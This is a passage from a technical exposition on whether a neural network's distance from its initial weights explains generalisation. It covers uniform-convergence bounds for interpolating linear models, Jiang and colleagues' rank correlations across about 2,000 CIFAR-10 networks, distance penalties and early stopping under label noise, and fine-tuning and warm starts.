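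For Nagarajan and Kolter's linear classifier, one surrogate sets $w_2$ to zero. It has a good uniform bound, but one must still show that $w_2$ rarely changes a prediction on new data. That follows from the angle between $w_2$ and new noise vectors, which distance from initialisation doesn't measure. Negrea and colleagues warn that a surrogate that ignores the data entirely makes the decomposition a tautology, so the choice of surrogate must help explain generalisation.

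### Considering only exact fits

*On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro, 2020) keeps the original predictor and restricts uniform convergence to predictors with zero error on the training sample. It studies linear regression with a few useful features and a huge number of junk features with total variance $\lambda$. The labels depend on the useful features, plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$.

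Gradient descent started from zero reaches the exact fit with the smallest norm, and that norm is its distance from initialisation. It fits the label noise using the junk features. Each training input has its own nearly orthogonal junk vector of squared length $\lambda$, so fitting the noise in one label adds about $\sigma^2/\lambda$ to the squared distance on average, and $r^2 \approx \sigma^2n/\lambda$ in total. The distance therefore grows with $n$ if $\lambda$ grows more slowly than $n$. But the junk features barely affect predictions on new inputs, and the test error approaches $\sigma^2$, the lowest possible.

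The usual bounds fail here too. Over the ball that just contains the smallest-norm fit, the largest difference between training and test error grows without limit as $n$ increases. Even if the class is restricted to the predictors that training typically returns, a two-sided bound is still at least $3\sigma^2$, although the true gap approaches $\sigma^2$. This is again because a sample's junk features can be reversed. A predictor trained on the reversed sample fits the original sample's noise with the wrong sign, so its errors on the original sample are twice the noise and its squared error is $4\sigma^2$.

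Considering only exact fits to the original sample excludes that predictor. Zhou and colleagues proved that, among exact fits with a norm of at most $\alpha$ times the smallest, the worst test error approaches $\alpha^2\sigma^2$. For example, a fit whose norm is 10% above the minimum has a test error of at most $1.21\sigma^2$ in the limit. In this setting, a low norm and an exact fit together guarantee a low test error, but neither is enough alone.

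Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, extended the result to linear regression with any Gaussian distribution of inputs. Subtracting the initial predictions from the labels turns their norms into distances from $w_0$. If $r$ is at least the distance from $w_0$ to the true weights, every exact fit within distance $r$ satisfies, with high probability,

$$\text{test error} \le (1+\gamma_n)\,\frac{r^2\,\mathbb{E}\|x\|^2}{n}$$

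where $\gamma_n$ shrinks at least as fast as order $n^{-1/4}$. In the junk-feature example, $r^2$ is about $\sigma^2n/\lambda$ and $\mathbb{E}\|x\|^2$ is close to $\lambda$ when $\lambda$ is large, so the bound approaches $\sigma^2$, the correct answer. The growth of $r$ does no harm because the bound contains the squared distance divided by $n$.

The constant also has to be right, because a bound twice as large would approach $2\sigma^2$ and could not show that the predictor is as good as possible. An earlier bound for more general data had a factor of up to $200{,}000\ln^3n$. Koehler and colleagues' proof requires Gaussian inputs, though they know of no reason why a tight bound should.

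Distance still fails as a complexity measure in Nagarajan and Kolter's classification example when the class is restricted in this way. Reversing the sign of $w_1$ while keeping $w_2$ fixed gives a classifier that is exactly as far from initialisation and still gets every training example right, with scores of about $32-4 = 28$. On new data its scores are about −4, so it is wrong almost every time. A classifier that doesn't use the signal at all can match the original training scores of 36 by moving only about 6% farther from initialisation, yet it does no better than chance on new data.

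This doesn't contradict the regression result, which bounds squared error. In the classification example, the trained classifier's scores on new inputs are about a ninth of those on training inputs. That would be a large error in regression, but a classification is correct as long as the score has the right sign.

### Regularisation and the path norm

Nagarajan and Kolter's results don't rule out that uniform convergence works when training includes explicit regularisation, such as weight decay. They set this case aside because the original puzzle was that networks generalise without such regularisation. Developers often train large models with weight decay, so this case covers much of current practice. But ordinary weight decay pulls the weights towards zero, so it doesn't necessarily keep them close to $W_0$.

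No published experiment shows whether the newest distance-based bound behaves better as $n$ grows. When Lei and Xie tested their path-norm bound, they varied only the width, not the number of images. The main term of their bound falls with $n$ only if the path norm grows more slowly than $\sqrt n$.

The closest evidence comes from Nagarajan and Kolter's experiments on networks with 50,000 hidden units, which included the earlier two-layer bound of Neyshabur, Li and colleagues without its explicit width term. At the measured rates, 256 times more data would make the bounds only 1.4 times smaller, while test error fell sevenfold. For a path-norm bound to shrink as fast as the test error, the path norm would have to grow considerably more slowly with $n$ than the Frobenius product in that earlier bound.

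A useful test would also need a different stopping rule. Lei and Xie allowed a fixed number of passes through the data, so the maximum number of steps grows in proportion to $n$. The time-dependent limit on $r$ then grows as $\sqrt n$, so the limit on $r/\sqrt n$ stays constant. Stopping at a fixed margin, as Nagarajan and Kolter did, would make runs with different amounts of data easier to compare.

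## Does moving less make a network generalise better?

A bound on test error can be true without helping to choose between networks. If distance from initialisation explains why some trained networks generalise better than others, then among networks that fit the training data equally well, those that moved less should usually have a smaller generalisation gap. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested about 40 complexity measures this way in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, and distance from initialisation was among those that failed.

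### Ranking two thousand networks

They trained $3^7 = 2{,}187$ convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, one for each combination of seven settings with three values each: batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, optimiser, weight decay and width. Dropout sets a random share of the hidden values to zero at each training step.

Each run stopped when the cross-entropy reached 0.01, and the few networks that never reached it were discarded. If every run had lasted the same number of epochs, some networks would have fitted the training data more closely than others, and the training loss alone would have predicted much of the generalisation gap.

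To compare rankings, they used Kendall's $\tau$. For every pair of networks, it checks whether the one with the larger distance also has the larger gap:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in opposite orders}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

A value of 1 means the two rankings are identical, −1 that one is the reverse of the other, and 0 that they are unrelated. Suppose three networks have distances of 10, 20 and 30 and gaps of 15, 12 and 13 percentage points. Only one of the three pairs, the second and third networks, is in the same order on both measures, so $\tau = (1-2)/3 = -0.33$.

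Across all the CIFAR-10 networks, distance from initialisation had a $\tau$ of −0.263 with the generalisation gap. In about 63% of pairs, the network that had moved farther had the smaller gap.

Jiang and colleagues also computed $\tau$ within groups of three networks that differed in only one setting, then averaged over the groups. The table gives these averages for distance and four other measures.

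| Setting that varies | Distance from initialisation | Steps to reach a loss of 0.1 | Norm of the weights | Path norm | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size | −0.317 | −0.664 | 0.236 | 0.252 | 0.570 |
| Dropout | −0.833 | −0.861 | −0.516 | 0.270 | 0.148 |
| Learning rate | −0.718 | −0.255 | 0.174 | 0.049 | 0.762 |
| Depth | 0.526 | 0.440 | 0.330 | 0.934 | 0.824 |
| Optimiser | −0.214 | −0.030 | 0.187 | 0.153 | 0.297 |
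| Weight decay | −0.669 | −0.628 | 0.124 | 0.338 | 0.741 |
| Width | −0.166 | 0.043 | −0.170 | 0.178 | 0.269 |
| All pairs | −0.263 | −0.264 | 0.073 | 0.373 | 0.484 |

Distance from initialisation ranked networks by generalisation gap in the wrong order for every setting except depth. The network that moved farther had the smaller gap in 86% of comparisons when only the learning rate differed, and in 92% when only dropout differed. The norm of the weights, measured from zero, predicted the order little better than chance.

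The path norm in the table is also measured from zero, not from the initial weights, so it differs from the path norm of the displacement that Lei and Xie use. Unlike distance, it doesn't change when ReLU units are rescaled in a way that leaves the network's function the same. Sharpness, the best of the flatness measures, is based on how far the weights can change in the worst direction, relative to their size, before training error exceeds 10%. A network is sharper when a smaller change is enough to pass that threshold.

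Five repetitions on CIFAR-10 gave nearly the same numbers. On SVHN, the average over the seven settings was again negative, at −0.22, but $\tau$ over all pairs was +0.18, because depth affected the gap so strongly that it dominated comparisons between networks with different settings. The overall $\tau$ therefore depends heavily on which settings an experimenter varies.

Distance from initialisation still ranked the generalisation gaps poorly when combined with a better measure. The amount of random noise that a network's weights tolerate, $\sigma$, had a $\tau$ of 0.303 when used alone. The PAC-Bayes measure that divides distance from initialisation by $\sigma$ had a $\tau$ of only 0.064, compared with 0.293 when the distance was replaced by the norm of the weights measured from zero. So centring the prior on $W_0$ made the ranking worse here, even though it can make a PAC-Bayes bound much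 tighter.

### Why the order comes out backwards

High learning rates, small batches and dropout all add randomness to training, and in these networks they tended to reduce the generalisation gap. Larger steps and more noise also move the weights farther. The settings could therefore affect both distance and test error without either of those affecting the other.

This could reverse the ranking. We can split the displacement into a part of length $a$ that affects the network's predictions and a part of length $b$, at right angles to it, that hardly does, so $r^2 = a^2+b^2$. If a higher learning rate reduces $a$ from 4 to 3 but increases $b$ from 3 to 10, the distance $r$ rises from 5 to about 10.4, even though the part that affects predictions has become smaller.

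A related explanation is that distance may partly reflect how long a network took to fit the data, since distance grows during training. In support of this, the table's column for the number of training steps looks much like the one for distance, with almost the same overall $\tau$. Networks with more dropout, more weight decay or smaller batches tended to take more steps to reach a loss of 0.1, and they had smaller gaps. Deeper networks tended to take fewer steps and also had smaller gaps. The explanation works less well for the learning rate, where the number of steps is only weakly related to the gap, but changing the learning rate also changes the size of the steps.

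Weight decay could also explain the negative correlation between distance and the generalisation gap, because it pulls the weights towards zero and so away from $W_0$. Jiang and colleagues checked this by looking only at networks trained without weight decay, and the correlation was still negative.

They also tried to separate the effect of a measure from the effects of the settings. For pairs of networks, they calculated how much knowing which network moved farther reduces the uncertainty about which has the larger gap. The result doesn't depend on the direction of the relationship, so a measure that was always wrong would score as well as one that was always right.

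| What is already known about the two networks | Reduction in uncertainty from knowing which moved farther |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.0% |
| Their learning rates | 2.0% |
| Their depths | 15.6% |

Distance adds less information once the learning rates are known, as expected if the learning rate is a common cause. It adds more once the depths are known, because depth is the one setting for which the relationship has the opposite sign. Jiang and colleagues scored each measure by the least information it added for any choice of up to two known settings. Distance scored 1.3%, the path norm 2.4% and sharpness 5.4%. The calculation can't rule out common causes that involve three or more settings.

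### Does the width result conflict with earlier measurements?

In Neyshabur and colleagues' two-layer networks, distance and test error both fell as the width increased. In Jiang and colleagues' networks, distance had a slightly negative correlation with the generalisation gap when only the width varied ($\tau$ = −0.166). Their table of correlations doesn't report how distance changed with width, but wider networks probably moved farther, because the number of parameters had almost the same correlation with the gap (−0.171). The two correlations would be identical if wider networks always moved farther. For networks stopped earlier, at a loss of 0.1, they agree to four decimal places.

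So distance probably rose with width in these networks, plausibly because of the optimisers and batch normalisation. Two of the three optimisers were Adam and RMSProp, which are similar. If they move each weight by about the same amount at any width, doubling a hidden layer's width quadruples its number of weights and doubles its distance. All the networks also used batch normalisation, so the direction of a unit's weights mattered more than their length. Turning a square layer's weights through a given angle takes a distance that grows as $\sqrt m$, like the layer's initial norm.

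The width result is weak evidence, because the wider network had the smaller generalisation gap in only about 59% of comparisons. In *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) started with 4,000 comparisons between settings that differed only in width. Only 328 remained after they removed those where the difference in the gap could be due to chance.

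### Testing the worst case instead of the average

Dziugaite and colleagues also object to averaging $\tau$ over many experiments. They argue that a theory of generalisation should predict the effect of every change within its scope, and that a good average can hide cases where the theory always fails.

They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN with different widths, depths, learning rates and training set sizes. Each comparison used two configurations that differed in one setting, with ten random seeds for each, giving 100 pairs of networks. They calculated how often each measure predicted the wrong direction of change in the generalisation gap, giving more weight to larger differences. Each measure's score was its highest error in any comparison.

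None of the 24 measures tested, all derived from those of Jiang and colleagues, did better than a coin flip by this standard. Each measure had at least one comparison in which it was wrong for every pair of seeds. Some measures based on PAC-Bayes theory still did well in a large share of the comparisons.

The averages also differed between the two studies. Jiang and colleagues found several measures that predicted the effect of depth well on CIFAR-10, while in Dziugaite and colleagues' networks none did much better than chance. Norm-based measures as a group predicted the effect of the learning rate best, although the learning rate was one of the settings where distance did worst in Jiang and colleagues' networks. Most of the networks in the earlier study used dropout and none in the later study did, so both sets of results may depend on the kinds of networks included.

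Even a perfect correlation between distance and generalisation would not show how changing the distance directly affects generalisation. Dziugaite and colleagues illustrate this with a linear classifier that separates the classes with the largest possible margin. A valid bound on its error contains the norm of its weights, but doubling the weights after training doubles the norm without changing any prediction. The norm is informative only because of how training produced it. A fairer test is to limit the distance during training.

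### Penalising distance when some labels are wrong

Jiang and colleagues point out two problems with testing a measure by penalising it during training. The penalty can make the loss harder to minimise, so a bad result might only mean that optimisation failed. The optimiser may also keep the measure small already, so an explicit penalty would add nothing.

Training data with wrong labels make a good test case, because fitting the wrong labels requires extra movement. Hu, Li and Yu (2019), in *Simple and Effective Regularization Methods for Training on Noisily Labeled Data*, added a penalty on squared distance to the squared loss:

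$$\frac12\sum_{i=1}^n\big(f_w(x_i)-\tilde y_i\big)^2 + \frac{\rho}{2}\,\|w-w_0\|^2$$

Here $\tilde y_i$ is the label in the training set, which may be wrong, and $\rho$ is the strength of the penalty. If the network is wide enough to be nearly linear in its weights and its output starts at zero, gradient descent converges to

$$f(x) = k(x)^\top(H+\rho I)^{-1}\tilde y$$

where $H$ is the tangent kernel and $k(x)$ contains the kernel's values between $x$ and the training inputs. This is kernel ridge regression, a standard method in statistics. Without the penalty, $\rho$ is zero and the network fits every label exactly. With it, the network fits only a fraction $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i+\rho)$ of the labels' component along the eigenvector of $H$ with eigenvalue $\lambda_i$. The penalty therefore has the most effect on the components that take the most movement to fit.

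For example, suppose the two-layer ReLU network with fixed output weights receives five similar inputs of length 1, all with true label +1, and each pair has an inner product of 0.9. The kernel's eigenvalue is 2.04 in the direction where all five outputs are equal and 0.115 in every perpendicular direction.

| | Distance moved | Output on the four correctly labelled inputs | Output on the fifth input |
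|---|---|---|---|
| All labels correct, no penalty | 1.6 | 1 | 1 |
| Fifth label wrong, no penalty | 5.4 | 1 | −1 |
| Fifth label wrong, $\rho = 0.5$ | 1.2 | 0.56 | 0.18 |

Fitting one wrong label more than triples the distance. That would increase the penalty by more than it reduces the training loss, so the network gives the fifth input the same sign as its neighbours, which is correct. The outputs on the other four inputs are smaller than 1 but still have the right sign.

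Hu and colleagues proved a bound on the error measured against true labels. Suppose that there are two classes and that a share $p$ of the training labels, less than half, has the wrong sign. If the diagonal entries of $H$ stay bounded on average, then with high probability the error is at most

$$\frac{\sqrt\rho+O(1)}{2}\sqrt{\frac{y^\top H^{-1}y}{n}} + \frac{1}{1-2p}\,O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac p\rho}\right)$$

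plus terms that vanish as $n$ grows. The vector $y$ contains the true labels, which the network never sees. Arora and colleagues' bound uses the labels in the training set instead, so it rises when some of them are wrong. If the true labels follow a simple rule, $y^\top H^{-1}y$ stays bounded as $n$ grows. Setting $\rho = \sqrt n$ then makes both terms of the new bound shrink as $n^{-1/4}$.

In experiments, the penalty worked about as well as early stopping (ending training before the network fits the wrong labels). Hu and colleagues trained a wide two-layer network to tell the digits 5 and 8 apart, and an 11-layer convolutional network to tell airplanes from automobiles. In both cases, the penalised network had a much lower test error than an unpenalised network trained until it fitted the noisy labels. The weights moved little in these networks, so the linear approximation was reasonable.

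They also proposed giving each training example an extra trainable variable that can absorb an error in its label. In the linear approximation, this changes the network's weights in the same way as the distance penalty. Of the two methods, they tested only this one on all ten CIFAR-10 classes, using a 34-layer ResNet and squared loss. With 60% of the labels wrong, it reached 83.9% test accuracy, compared with 78.7% for early stopping. With correct labels, the figures were 94.3% and 93.9%. But the ResNet was probably far from the linear regime, where the two methods aren't guaranteed to be equivalent, so these results can't be attributed to a shorter distance.

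### Early stopping also limits distance

The linear approximation explains why the penalty and early stopping perform similarly. After $k$ steps of size $\eta$, gradient descent has fitted a fraction $1-(1-\eta\lambda_i)^k$ of the component along eigenvector $i$. For small eigenvalues this fraction is about $\eta k\lambda_i$, while with the penalty it is about $\lambda_i/\rho$. The training time $\eta k$ therefore acts like $1/\rho$, and stopping earlier is like using a stronger penalty.

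*Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise* (Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak, 2019) proves that early stopping can completely remove the effect of wrong labels when the data lie in tight clusters. The proof assumes that all inputs in a cluster have the same true label and that at most a small fixed fraction of the labels in each cluster is wrong. The network has one hidden layer with a smooth activation function and fixed output weights. If it is wide enough, gradient descent reaches a point where the network gives the true label to every input in the clusters, including the mislabelled training examples.

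By then the distance from initialisation is at most of order $\sqrt K$, if the cluster centres are well separated and the clusters are tight enough. This bound depends on the number of clusters $K$ and not on the number of examples $n$, because fitting one example in a cluster nearly fits the others. The required width doesn't depend on $n$ either.

Fitting the wrong labels takes much more movement than fitting the right ones. Suppose two inputs are a distance $\varepsilon$ apart and their labels differ by $\delta$. Li and colleagues showed that, for small $\varepsilon$, any weights near the random start that fit both labels must lie at least a distance of order $\delta/\varepsilon$ from it. The random network's output varies smoothly with its input, so the weights have to move far enough to produce the steep change between the two points.

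The same behaviour appeared on MNIST, where the data don't strictly satisfy the theorem's assumptions. With half of the training labels replaced at random, a four-layer convolutional network trained with early stopping still predicted the true labels of nearly 100% of the training images. When training continued, the network fitted the wrong labels and its test accuracy fell. In a smaller experiment with 3,000 images, networks had to move farther from initialisation to reach the same training accuracy when more labels were wrong.

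These results are compatible with the negative correlations. Jiang and colleagues compared networks that had all reached the same low training loss on correct labels, whereas the penalty and early stopping help by preventing the network from reaching a low loss on wrong labels. The results therefore show that limiting distance can be a good way to avoid fitting errors in the data, but not that, of two networks that fit the data equally well, the one that moved less will generalise better.

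### Starting from pretrained weights

Developers often take a network trained on a large dataset and fine-tune it on a smaller one. Distance from $w_0$ then has a different meaning, because $w_0$ already contains useful information. A random network predicts no better than chance, so staying close to it helps only if the network still moves far enough to learn the task. Staying close to a pretrained network can preserve features that it could not have learned from the small dataset.

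In the formula for nearly linear models, $r^2 = e_0^\top H^{-1}e_0$, the distance $r$ depends on the initial errors $e_0$. If the network in the five-input example already outputs 0.8 on every input, fitting five correct labels of +1 takes a distance of 0.3 instead of 1.6. If it initially outputs −0.8 on every input, the distance is 2.8. A short distance from a pretrained start therefore partly measures how well the old task matches the new one. Bounds for a ball around $w_0$ still apply if the pretraining didn't use the new training examples.

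In *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018) proposed L2-SP, a penalty on squared distance from the pretrained weights. They recommended it as the standard penalty for fine-tuning because ordinary weight decay pulls the weights towards zero and away from what the network has learned. In *Distance-Based Regularisation of Deep Networks for Fine-Tuning*, Gouk, Hospedales and Pontil (2021) instead set a hard limit on the distance. They derived this method from a generalisation bound and found that it worked better than penalties, which don't directly limit the distance.

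Fine-tuning can also make a network worse at what it could do before. Weight distance predicts this forgetting imperfectly, because the effect of moving the weights depends on the direction. In the five-input example, moving the weights by 1 can change the vector of outputs by 1.4 in one direction, by 0.3 in others and not at all in most. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that forgetting in language models tracked the change in their outputs, measured as the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models on the new task. In their tests, measures of how far the weights had moved predicted forgetting less accurately.

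### Warm starts

In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams tested whether pretraining on data from the same task provides a good starting point. They trained networks to convergence on half of the available training images, then continued training on all of them. They compared these warm-started networks with others trained on all the images from a random initialisation.

| Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Fresh start | Warm start |
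|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, SGD | 56.2% | 51.7% |
| ResNet-18, Adam | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| Three-layer network, SGD | 39.0% | 37.4% |
| Three-layer network, Adam | 39.4% | 36.1% |
| Logistic regression, SGD | 40.5% | 39.6% |
| Logistic regression, Adam | 33.8% | 33.3% |

The accuracies are low partly because the experiments used a small learning rate and no data augmentation, and held out a third of the images for testing. The warm-started ResNets fitted the training data as well as the freshly initialised ones but did worse on new images. Even a few epochs on the first half of the data caused some of this gap, and weight decay did not remove it.

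In a linear model with squared loss, a warm start would make no difference. Let $w_{\text{half}}$ be the exact fit to the first half of the data that is nearest to $w_0$. Any weights $v$ that fit all the data also fit the first half, so by Pythagoras

$$\|v-w_0\|^2 = \|w_{\text{half}}-w_0\|^2 + \|v-w_{\text{half}}\|^2$$

The first term on the right is fixed, so among the weights that fit all the data, those nearest to $w_{\text{half}}$ are also nearest to $w_0$. Gradient descent therefore reaches the same weights from either start. If the first stage covers a distance of 4 and the second a distance of 3, the final model lies 3 from the warm start and 5 from the random one, but it computes the same function in both cases, so the shorter distance doesn't make it simpler. A bound for a ball around $w_{\text{half}}$ could use only the examples that weren't used to find $w_{\text{half}}$, as with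 a prior learned from part of the data.

The argument also applies approximately to networks in the lazy regime, so the lower accuracy of the warm-started ResNets suggests that they were not in that regime. For networks outside it, the initial weights can matter as much as the distance the weights move during training.

Ash and Adams found learning rates and batch sizes that let warm-started networks match fresh ones, but training then took about as long as starting again. They also found that networks whose final weights were less correlated with the warm start tended to have higher test accuracy, so here it was better to move away from the starting point than to stay near it. They found no such pattern for logistic regression.

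Their own remedy is to multiply all the weights by a factor below 1 and add a little random noise before the second stage. In one experiment, a ResNet received 1,000 new CIFAR-10 images at a time. With a factor of 0.6, it was as accurate as a network retrained from scratch after each batch, and it trained much faster. Smaller factors sometimes gave even better accuracy.

They suggest that this may support a link between generalisation and distance from initialisation, because shrinking brings the weights closer to their original random values than a plain warm start does. Shrinking does this only if the first stage moved the weights far enough. Suppose the displacement is at right angles to the initial weights $w_0$. Ignoring the added noise, multiplying the weights by 0.6 brings them closer to $w_0$ only if the displacement was more than half as long as $w_0$. For a layer with an initial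 norm of 32 and a displacement of 3, shrinking would increase the distance from 3 to 12.9. Ash and Adams explain the method's success differently. After a warm start, the new images produce much larger gradients than the old ones, and shrinking the weights makes the gradients more equal in size.

Pretraining on a different dataset can help or hurt, depending on how much new data there is. Ash and Adams trained a ResNet-18 on one image dataset and then on varying fractions of another. Starting from the pretrained weights often helped when the second dataset was small, but a random start frequently did better once the second dataset was large enough. When the two datasets were very different, a random start was sometimes better at every size.
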